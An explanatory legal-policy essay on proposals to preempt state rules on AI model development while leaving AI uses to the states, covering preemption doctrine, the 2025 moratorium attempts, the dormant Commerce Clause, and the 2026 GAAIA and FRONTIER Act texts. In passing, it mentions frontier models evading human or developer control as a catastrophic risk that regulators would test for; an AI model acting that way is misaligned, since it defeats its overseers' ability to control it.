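# Preempting state rules on AI model development while leaving AI uses to the states

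## What preemption is, and how an AI model becomes a product

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI). A federal law displaces a state law when the two conflict or when Congress has decided that states should stay out of a subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. Under the more recent proposals, Congress would set the rules for building AI models, and states would keep their rules on how people and companies use AI, for example in hiring, health care or chatbots for children. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted this development-use split, and House members were rewriting the leading bill.

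### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it over their own state's laws. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied. Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a preemption clause, which states which state laws the statute displaces. It is implied when no such clause covers the state law, but a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace it. A court may infer this when federal rules are so thorough that they occupy a whole field (such as nuclear safety), when a company could not obey both sets of rules, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

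A savings clause lists state laws that the federal statute leaves in force. In AI proposals, the list usually includes generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud or negligence, which bind everyone and do not single out AI.

The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 shows how the two clauses work together. Its preemption clause bars states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differs from the federal one. Its savings clause says that a company that complies with the federal rules can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause did not block such suits. The Court reasoned that the word "a" implied separate enactments, such as statutes, rather than the general body of judge-made law, and that "or regulation" would have been unnecessary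 if "law" covered everything. It found support for this reading in the savings clause. So a state legislature could not require a safety device that the federal rules left out, but a jury applying state law might still make the manufacturer pay damages for leaving it off.

A boat maker's liability could turn partly on an indefinite article, which suggests that the wording of an AI bill will matter a great deal. Even careful drafting has limits, because courts can find preemption that a statute doesn't state. The federal car safety statute has a savings clause much like the one for boats, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court agreed that the statute did not expressly preempt injury suits against a carmaker, but held that the federal safety rules preempted them by implication. Courts have also sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers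 over health and safety. A 2016 decision suggested that this presumption no longer applies once a statute has a preemption clause, and Adkins and colleagues report that the federal appeals courts have disagreed about this since.

Congress has no power to give orders to state legislatures, so the Supreme Court treats a preemption clause as a rule about private parties, even though such clauses are often worded as orders to the states. The clause in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, gives airlines a federal right to set prices, routes and services without state interference. A clause on AI would need to give a similar right to someone, most likely the companies that build models, so it would have to identify those companies and the activity it protects.

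### From raw data to a hiring tool

An AI model is a trained set of numerical weights that turns inputs into outputs. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, so a single model can be used in many regulated fields. Suppose one company builds a general-purpose language model, and a second company later uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants and sells that tool to employers. The stages below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

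The first company starts with data. Its staff and hired data workers collect a huge number of examples, largely from the internet, then clean them, delete duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private material. Choices at this stage affect what the finished model can do. For example, developers can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

The next step is pre-training, in which the company feeds the data through a neural network. The network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and the strengths of the connections between nodes are called weights. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, and over billions or trillions of examples the network learns the patterns in the data. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which the company may own or rent from a computing provider. The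 result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little refinement.

The company then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further so that its weights change again. It may train the model on a specific set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray reports for a model meant for radiologists. It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The company typically alternates between fine-tuning and testing until the results meet its specifications.

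Before customers can use even a well-tested model, the company has to combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. It may also add "scaffolding", extra code that lets the model plan and carry out tasks on a computer. The result is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with an interface and other components.

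At release the company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over a connection called an API, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The second company connects to the model, writes instructions for judging résumés, adds its own filters and builds an interface for recruiters. If it has suitable access, it may also fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions. An employer then buys the tool and runs it on real applicants, though the company that trained the model may never have had hiring in mind.

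Developers keep working on a model after its release. They gather feedback from users, fix problems, connect the model to new databases and often continue fine-tuning it. Because development and use overlap in time, a statute could not separate them simply by using the release date as the boundary.

These stages differ greatly in cost. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies can do it. But researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples drawn from a stronger model, and a great many companies can do something similar.

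The terms used in the legal debate fit this chain only roughly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (how the network is arranged), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. By that definition, the recruiter's screen and the second company's filters belong to the system, while fine-tuning changes the model. A developer builds a model or, in many state laws, a system. A deployer uses a system or offers it to the public. In the hiring example, the first company is a developer and the employer is a deployer. The second company can be both, since it built a system and offers it to customers. If it fine-tuned the weights, it also helped build the model.

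Existing legal texts do not settle these questions. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, as well as the academic literature, and found the definitions ambiguous and inconsistent at the boundary between model and system. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which explain a model only by its role inside a system. A statute barring states from regulating model development would therefore depend on the less developed set of definitions.

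### Two failed bans and an executive order

The first attempts at preemption did not need these distinctions, because they covered everything. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the text, states could not have enforced "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with limited exceptions. The bill defined models and systems separately, but the difference mattered little because states would have lost the power to regulate either one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the provision, arguing that entrepreneurs could not cope with fifty different sets of rules.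 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee in charge, called it a "giveaway to big tech".

Charlie Bullock (2025) argued in *AI Federalism* that the AI moratorium was broader than any earlier attempt to preempt state law without a federal scheme to replace it. The Airline Deregulation Act also removed state rules without substituting federal ones, but only on rates, routes and services. State laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing stayed in force. The moratorium would have preempted nearly every state law aimed at AI, and Congress had no substitute ready.

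In the Senate, the sponsors renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", added exceptions (including one for generally applicable laws), tied it to federal broadband grants and at one point cut its length from ten years to five. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which presents Senator Maria Cantwell's case against the provision, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the provision's opponents. Axios (2025) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, dropped a compromise she had reached with the provision's author, Ted Cruz, and offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025.

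Republican leaders tried again that November through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* describes this version as overriding most state AI laws, again with no federal framework to replace them. In December they left the provision out of the final bill.

Senate voting rules help explain why proposals became narrower after that. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but ordinary legislation can face a filibuster, and Republicans in 2025 needed seven Democratic votes to end one. Bullock concluded that any new moratorium would need to include substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance. He also thought that developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, was largely a matter of interstate commerce and so belonged in principle with the federal government, while states had the stronger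 claim to local questions of health and safety. This is close to the reasoning behind the development-use split, though Bullock did not want Congress to fix a permanent boundary. He favored preempting narrow, well-understood kinds of state law for perhaps two years at a time, then reassessing.

President Trump meanwhile acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold part of the broadband money from states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways existing federal powers might override state rules. His advisers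 were to draft a preemption bill that spared state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. The order did not distinguish between building AI and using it. The one state law it singled out was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerned the decisions AI systems make about people.

In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary on a leaked draft of the order, Bullock (2025) explained that a president generally cannot preempt state law on his own authority, and that a federal agency can do so only where Congress has given it the power. He expected the threat to states' grant money to matter most in practice, since smaller states with large rural populations need the broadband funds, while California or New York can manage without them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted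 that only the Justice Department, which set up its task force on January 9, met the order's March 11 deadline. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's main federal moves as an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. But under the framework, states should also not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when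 someone else uses their models to break the law. House members then tried to turn the idea into statutory language in two 2026 texts, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) and the narrower FRONTIER Act.

If a state forbids hiring tools like the one above to disadvantage applicants because of their race, that appears to be a rule about use. The second company might be able to comply by rewriting its instructions or adding a filter, neither of which changes the model. But it might have to fine-tune the weights, or ask the first company to change the model for everyone, including the hospitals and schools that use it. The hiring rule would then change how a company builds a general-purpose model. Lawmakers who want to divide development from use, however they draw the line, have to decide whether the law can separate the two when one model serves many fields.

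## The case for federal rules on building models and state rules on using them

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for the development-use split since January 2025. It invests in AI startups, so it stands to gain if they face fewer rules. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, urged lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how models are built. Eight days later, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025), he added that Congress should handle any laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models. Someone who wants strict rules on model building could reject the first argument and still agree that Congress should write those rules.

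The firm later combined them in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would lead on regulating model development, states would police harmful use, and injured people could still sue for damages. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to publish a few facts, such as the models' intended uses and the period their training data covers. But a16z would accept more preemption than this. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation, Perault said the firm had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state rules on use as well.

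Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made a constitutional case for the same division before a House subcommittee in September 2025. In his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), which cites Perault's first essay, he called the development of frontier models "a national undertaking" and said states should set rules for uses within their borders. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins also found the case for federal law strongest in model development, but they thought blanket preemption of state AI law was probably unnecessary for now.

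### One model for the whole country

Frazier's main argument starts from how much time and computing power it takes to train a model. A developer can't do "50 different training runs", one for each state. Suppose California required developers to remove all medical records from their training data. A company would probably train one model without the records and offer it everywhere, because it would not want to lose its Californian customers. People in Montana would then use a model shaped by California's legislature, though they can't vote in California. In the conversation with a16z, Frazier compared this to letting one state redesign the engine of every American car, but he had no objection to a state setting its own speed limits.

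Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion on economic grounds. A model costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to serve to one more customer, and a company can base many products on it. In such a market, companies gain more from a single rule than consumers are likely to gain from local variation. They see less need for uniformity in uses such as evaluating mortgage applications, where states have long experience and can usefully experiment.

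The argument is strongest where state rules on training contradict each other. If one state demanded a kind of training data that another banned, no single model could satisfy both. If one state is merely stricter than the rest, a developer can train one model that follows the strictest rule and sell it everywhere. The strict state then has a good deal of influence over everyone else, which is Frazier's complaint.

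Many rules for developers also don't require changes to the training run. A company can meet some of them by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than a training run, and others by publishing a document. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. Even the car comparison is awkward for Frazier, because Congress has let California seek its own vehicle emission standards since 1967.

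In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that the "much-feared chaos" from conflicting state rules had not materialized. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, for instance, and 17 had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers, and it has since replaced that law with a less onerous one, as Charlie Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Frazier himself told a16z that the "vast majority" of the roughly 1,100 state bills of 2025 were narrow and dealt with local concerns.

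*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, describes a newer Tennessee law that makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. Engine says courts could also order a company to shut down or retrain the model. If Tennessee can apply this law to training done in other states, a developer could not comply by changing only what it offers in Tennessee. That would be much closer to what Frazier fears than a requirement to publish a safety plan.

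### The dormant Commerce Clause

Frazier and a16z also argue that the Constitution already limits what states can do here. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred from this a limit on the states that applies even when Congress has not legislated. The core rule of this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is that a state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors.

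A law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike can also fail if it burdens interstate trade too heavily, the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Courts judge such laws by the Pike balancing test, named after a 1970 case in which Arizona required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. The challenger must first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The court then upholds the law unless that burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

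Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that several state AI laws might fail this test. One of their examples was New York's RAISE Act, which the governor had not yet signed. The bill covered any model "deployed" in New York, so a developer in Washington State might be liable because another company had built a New York service on its model. A developer that publishes its weights cannot keep them out of New York. It may also be unable to pass on its costs, because many people use AI models for free.

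The Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) poses a difficulty for this argument. California's Proposition 12 banned the sale of whole pork from any state if it came from breeding pigs confined too tightly to turn around freely, or from their immediate offspring. The producers pointed out that Californians ate 13 percent of the nation's pork but raised hardly any pigs, so nearly all the cost would fall on farmers elsewhere.

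The producers mainly argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected this argument. The majority observed that nearly all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders, and that the older cases the producers cited were about states protecting their own businesses.

The producers also lost under Pike, but the five justices who ruled against them disagreed on why. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could weigh the farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought courts could, but that the producers' complaint did not show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four justices thought it did, and would have sent the case back for a lower court to apply the test. Perault and Ramaswamy write that these four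 would have invalidated the law, which overstates the justices' position.

Frazier told Congress that the Supreme Court's pork case doesn't settle the matter for AI, because "a pig is a pig" while a model trained for one state differs from a model trained for another. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) he added that farmers could raise some pigs under California's rules and others as before, whereas a developer cannot divide a training run by state. The difference is real but probably smaller than he suggests. The pork producers lost even though they had told the Court, in the question it agreed to review in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2022), that farmers' costs would reach consumers everywhere because companies cut up a single pig and sell the parts nationwide.

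Only four justices joined the passage that relied on farmers' freedom to separate their operations or leave the California market. A developer could show that separating models by market is harder than separating herds, and convince a court that the burden is substantial, but still lose if the judges think they cannot weigh a company's costs against a state's safety concerns.

*Ross* left some room for a challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices did not decide how to treat conflicting requirements from different states. They also distinguished Proposition 12 from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes that passage in discussing whether such laws are unconstitutional and why. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down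 a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled sales outside Minnesota.

A developer would therefore have a better chance of successfully challenging a state law that punished a company with no business in the state for training a model elsewhere than one that set conditions for selling a model to the state's own residents. The second kind of law resembles Proposition 12, which set similar conditions on selling pork.

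Congress can still act. The dormant Commerce Clause matters only where Congress has not legislated, and the Court in *Ross* said that Congress could write national rules for pork. Frazier's claim that authority over frontier models already belongs "exclusively" to the national government looks doubtful after that decision. The decision does not affect his policy argument for a federal statute, and it gives people who want uniform rules more reason to seek them from Congress than from the courts.

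### Aiming at harmful uses

Perault compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not prescribe how to make hammers. He says lawmakers likewise left the technical protocols behind websites and email alone, and people who used them to break the law were still liable. In his view, a rule about how engineers train a model "does not directly protect consumers", while a law against fraud protects them whatever tool the fraudster uses. He thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair business practices cover most of the harm, and that prosecutors may need technical training and more resources, but not new laws on model development.

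This reasoning works well when someone chose to cause harm, or when a company controls the product that caused it. If an employer's hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race, the state can act against the employer without knowing how the model works. But the employer may be unable to find or fix the cause if it lies in a model another company trained.

The reasoning works badly for rare, very large harms. Punishing someone who used AI to help carry out a biological attack would not help the people already killed, so a government worried about such an attack would want to know beforehand what a model can do.

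a16z's roadmap goes some way toward accepting this. As one option, it proposes that a federal office test models for capabilities such as assisting chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and evading human control. These are properties of a model, which a tester can look for before anyone has misused it. The firm's position is now less that governments should regulate only use than that the federal government should be the one to examine models.

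The hammer comparison is a weak argument for having Congress, rather than the states, regulate model development. If an AI model is like a hammer, neither should regulate how companies build it. If it is more like a car or a boat, federal safety rules make sense, but that leaves open whether states may add their own.

Perault and Ramaswamy also claim that no provision of the RAISE Act strengthened protection against unsafe or harmful uses of AI. Yet they quote its requirement that developers adopt safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which was plainly aimed at preventing harm. They may be right to doubt that the required procedures would make anyone safer, and they point out that a malicious developer could comply with them on paper.

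Frazier has tried to define the line between building AI models and using them. His *Framework* includes a draft bill that would stop states from regulating "AI innovation" for three years unless they obtained a waiver. He uses "innovation" to mean designing and training models and deciding how to release them for general use. States could still regulate "AI use" in areas such as schools, hospitals and hiring.

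A state rule would lose that protection if it effectively regulated how companies train models for the national market, even if it was written as a rule on use. It would keep the protection if it mainly affected activity within the state and had only a trivial influence on model design. Under this test, a ban on discriminatory hiring tools would probably survive if most companies could comply without retraining the model. If they could not, the ban might be preempted, even though the legislature's purpose and the applicant's injury would be the same.

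### What differing rules cost small companies

Perault argues that differing state rules on model development would hurt startups most. A large technology company may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, and can assign engineers to deal with a new law without delaying its products. A startup may have no full-time lawyer, and every engineer it moves to compliance is one fewer building the product. A fixed cost plausibly weighs more heavily on a small firm, but Perault doesn't estimate what differing rules would cost, and other advocates' figures mostly measure something else.

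A common estimate is that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) attributes the figure to "industry estimates". ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group for app makers, puts it at 17.22 percent of the total cost of building a regulated system and says it comes from an EU-funded study. The figure covers the cost of complying with regulation, so it doesn't show how much more a company would pay because two American states have different rules.

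Fortune also reports that California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year. Those requirements come from a single state and are not rules on building models.

California's official cost assessment for its privacy regulations at least has a clear method, which the American Enterprise Institute describes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. The regulations require some businesses to carry out risk assessments. After talking to people in the industry, its economists assumed that each business would spend 120 hours on these in the first year, at $56.40 an hour, the simple average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers.

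The cost is about $6,800 per business. The total ranges from $89 million to roughly $354 million, depending on how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law have to do the work. The cost could be higher for a startup that has to hire an outside law firm, because the calculation uses lawyers' wages rather than their fees. But this is also a forecast about one state's privacy rules, and it provides little evidence about training models.

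Fortune's most alarming number comes from Harvard Kennedy School researchers, who describe a "compliance trap". They calculated that a 200 percent rise in a startup's fixed compliance costs would cut its operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. If nothing else changed, that 20-point fall would mean the startup was already spending a tenth of its revenue on these costs. The calculation shows how exposed such a company would be, but it doesn't establish that state AI laws would triple any company's compliance costs.

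Evidence from Europe better supports the idea that regulation hits small firms harder. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of the European privacy law which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent, compared with less than 5 percent for large ones. But that law applies across the whole European Union, so if it hurt small firms more, a single federal AI law could do the same.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The projection covers only that law, which Colorado has since replaced. The App Association has been more careful at times. It warned of "heavy costs on small businesses" but also acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", according to S&P Global.

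The argument about small companies is reasonable, but none of these estimates isolates the extra cost of having different state rules on building models.

It is also unclear how many small companies such rules would reach. Policy experts at Engine told S&P Global that the RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products. But Perault and Ramaswamy note that the act applied only above a threshold tied to the cost of training a model, and few startups train models on that scale. Far more, like the firm that sells the hiring tool, build products on other companies' models. These startups mostly face state rules on use, which the development-use split would leave in place. A startup selling in thirty states could still have to follow thirty different laws on hiring tools or chatbots. The split would do more for small firms that train or fine-tune models themselves, especially if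 other states copied Tennessee.

### Expertise in Washington

The last argument is that the federal government is better able than the states to judge the most serious risks. Frazier told Congress that AI has made it easier for bad actors to create and use biological weapons, and that defenses have not kept pace. Federal agencies have scientists who study such weapons and access to classified intelligence about who might use them, and state regulators generally lack both. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the federal government can recruit technical experts more easily than fifty states can. It already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks, although Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in 2025 that CAISI lagged well behind its British counterpart.

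Bullock makes this argument most fully. He thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the country may need demanding regulation, and only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to carry it out. An agency can't acquire the staff and experience for this in a few months, so he wants Congress to start building that capacity now.

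Bullock illustrates the problem with Illinois's frontier law, which requires independent audits of AI companies. The law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. The AI company pays the auditor, so he expects auditors to compete by going easy on their clients. GAAIA would let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licenses and write rules on conflicts of interest. He sees a similar weakness in California's transparency law, under which Elon Musk's xAI can comply by publishing a cursory account of its safety practices. Under GAAIA, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents.

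Bullock's case for a statute grew stronger in June 2026, when the Trump administration used its export-control powers to stop the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise, using powers that Congress had not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. He does not say whether the decision was right.

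The federal government has more resources than the states but may not use them well. Bullock himself doubts that the Commerce Department would make this work a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single federal regulator could become a bottleneck and slow innovation more than the states would have. That should worry a16z, which wants federal leadership partly because it expects lighter burdens on startups.

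The argument also doesn't require preemption. CAISI could test models for dangerous capabilities while California continued to require companies to publish their safety plans. Frazier said state laws must not get in the way of national defense against biological weapons, but he gave no example of one that had. Preemption would be easier to justify if a state rule forced a company to reveal sensitive findings or contradicted a federal instruction. Even then, Congress could override that one rule without preempting the others.

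Bullock therefore supports most of GAAIA's federal program but opposes its preemption clause. He would accept Congress replacing the states' frontier laws on transparency, incident reporting and audits with stronger federal rules on the same subjects. But he believes GAAIA would also displace many other laws and, for three years, stop states from responding to new risks. Whether he is right depends on what the bill means by "specifically regulating" the development of a model.

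## How the bills of 2026 word the line

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to preempt state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed, according to Bullock's commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had persuaded her. She and Obernolte released GAAIA as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with the support of two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, and in November Trahan's office described a revised version.

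GAAIA preempts state laws according to the activity they regulate, while the FRONTIER Act preempts them according to whom they burden and on what subject. This difference substantially changes what states could still do.

### The June draft

GAAIA runs to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it deals with other matters, such as research funding and job-market data. Section 121, the preemption clause, would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

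The word "specifically" protects laws that affect model development only incidentally. Negligence law, for example, may push a company to test its model more carefully, but it also applies to boat makers. The word helps less with a state law that names AI and does several things at once. The draft's findings, quoted in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, refer to state regulation "specifically targeting" model development. "Targeting" suggests that the legislature's aim matters, whereas a law can regulate something without aiming at it. Courts would have to decide how much weight to give each word.

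*A Missing Word* replies to Bullock, who described GAAIA's preemption as broad. It objects that he overlooked the word "model", which appears throughout the draft, and that a ban on regulating "AI development" would be much broader than a ban on regulating "AI model development". This is a fair point. In the hiring example, a state rule on how to design the second company's filters or recruiter's screen would regulate AI development but not model development.

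But the clause also contains the word "any", so it covers small models as well as frontier models, and it applies whatever a state's reason for regulating them, whether racial bias, copyright or mass-casualty attacks. Bullock's description is therefore still reasonable with the missing word restored.

The meaning of "development" matters just as much. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office lists the main terms that GAAIA defines, including "artificial intelligence models", "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "substantial modification". "Development", "deploy" and plain "developer" are not on the list, and the summary of section 121 doesn't explain them either. If the second company fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions, it is probably developing a model in the ordinary sense. It is also preparing a product for one regulated use, which is the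 kind of activity the sponsors say they want to leave to the states.

The exemptions give a better idea of where the sponsors meant to put the line. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists what states would keep:

- generally applicable laws, such as those on civil rights, labor, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material
- remedies under the common law, including product liability claims
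- laws on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including offering or using products that contain one

Under the common-law exemption, someone injured by an AI product could still sue the company that built the model. The exemption makes this explicit, whereas in the boat case the Supreme Court had to work out from an indefinite article whether common-law suits survived.

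The exemption for deployment is harder to apply because it refers to a point in time, and fine-tuning often continues after release. If a state required a company to retrain a chatbot that had encouraged users to harm themselves, the retraining would be model development but would also happen after deployment. The examples Trahan's office gives all concern AI systems and products, so a court might limit the exemption to those. It might also read the words literally and let the state rule stand.

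Releasing a model raises the same difficulty. The exemption covers activities that occur "upon" deployment, and its examples include distributing and offering products. A state could therefore argue that it may forbid companies from offering any chatbot whose underlying model has not passed a particular test. Such a law would regulate what companies offer in the state, but they could comply only by getting the model to pass the test during development or soon after it.

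Trahan's office had trouble classifying a California law that requires large AI companies to mark the images, audio and video their products generate. The office says GAAIA would preempt part of the law but doesn't say which part. Most of the law looks like a rule on use, because a product adds the mark each time someone uses it, well after deployment. The office evidently thinks some of the law also regulates model development.

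The same document distinguishes state laws that GAAIA would "federalize" from laws it would "preempt". The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are in the first group because the draft would replace them with similar federal duties. The second group includes a California law on summaries of training data, for which the draft has no equivalent duty. Although the title of Section 121 uses the word "federalization", the section would preempt the laws in both groups, whether or not Congress has put anything in their place.

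Section 121 would expire three years after enactment. Trahan's office says this would force Congress to "remain engaged" as the technology and the case law change. Obernolte's summary gives an expiry date for the preemption clause but none for the duties on developers, so those duties would apparently continue. State laws would probably become enforceable again, since a ban on enforcing a law does not repeal it. Developers could then face federal and state rules on the same subjects unless Congress extended the ban.

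In return for the preemption clause, GAAIA would place new federal duties on the companies that build the most capable models. According to Obernolte's summary, a large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. It would also have to hire an independent, CAISI-licensed verification organization to check whether it followed the plan and whether the plan was good enough. Frontier developers would publish a report with each new frontier model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

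The states would also help enforce these rules. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' nonpublic reports and could sue under the federal law. Trahan's office compares this to the Clean Air Act and calls it "cooperative federalism". A state could no longer write its own rule on these subjects, but it could enforce the national one if the federal government did not.

### The FRONTIER Act

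The House received the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the June draft so that its sponsors could develop a better bill. He credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it.

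The sponsors changed the preemption clause completely. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety practices and test results
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks, including any requirement to obtain a certificate or register before releasing a model
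- reports to government about safety and security incidents

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

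States could therefore enact or keep many laws that GAAIA would have preempted. A state could require every developer to summarize its training data, as long as the requirement didn't concern catastrophic risk. It could also require developers to test general-purpose models for racial bias before releasing them. The following table applies the two texts to some possible state rules.

| Possible state rule | GAAIA draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
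|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers must publish their plans for catastrophic risks | Barred for three years | Barred with no end date |
| All model developers must summarize their training data | Barred for three years | Allowed |
| Model developers must test for racial bias before release | Probably barred for three years | Allowed |
| Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties | Unclear, because release is also deployment | Probably allowed by section 9 |
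| Employers must check their hiring tools for racial bias | Allowed | Allowed |

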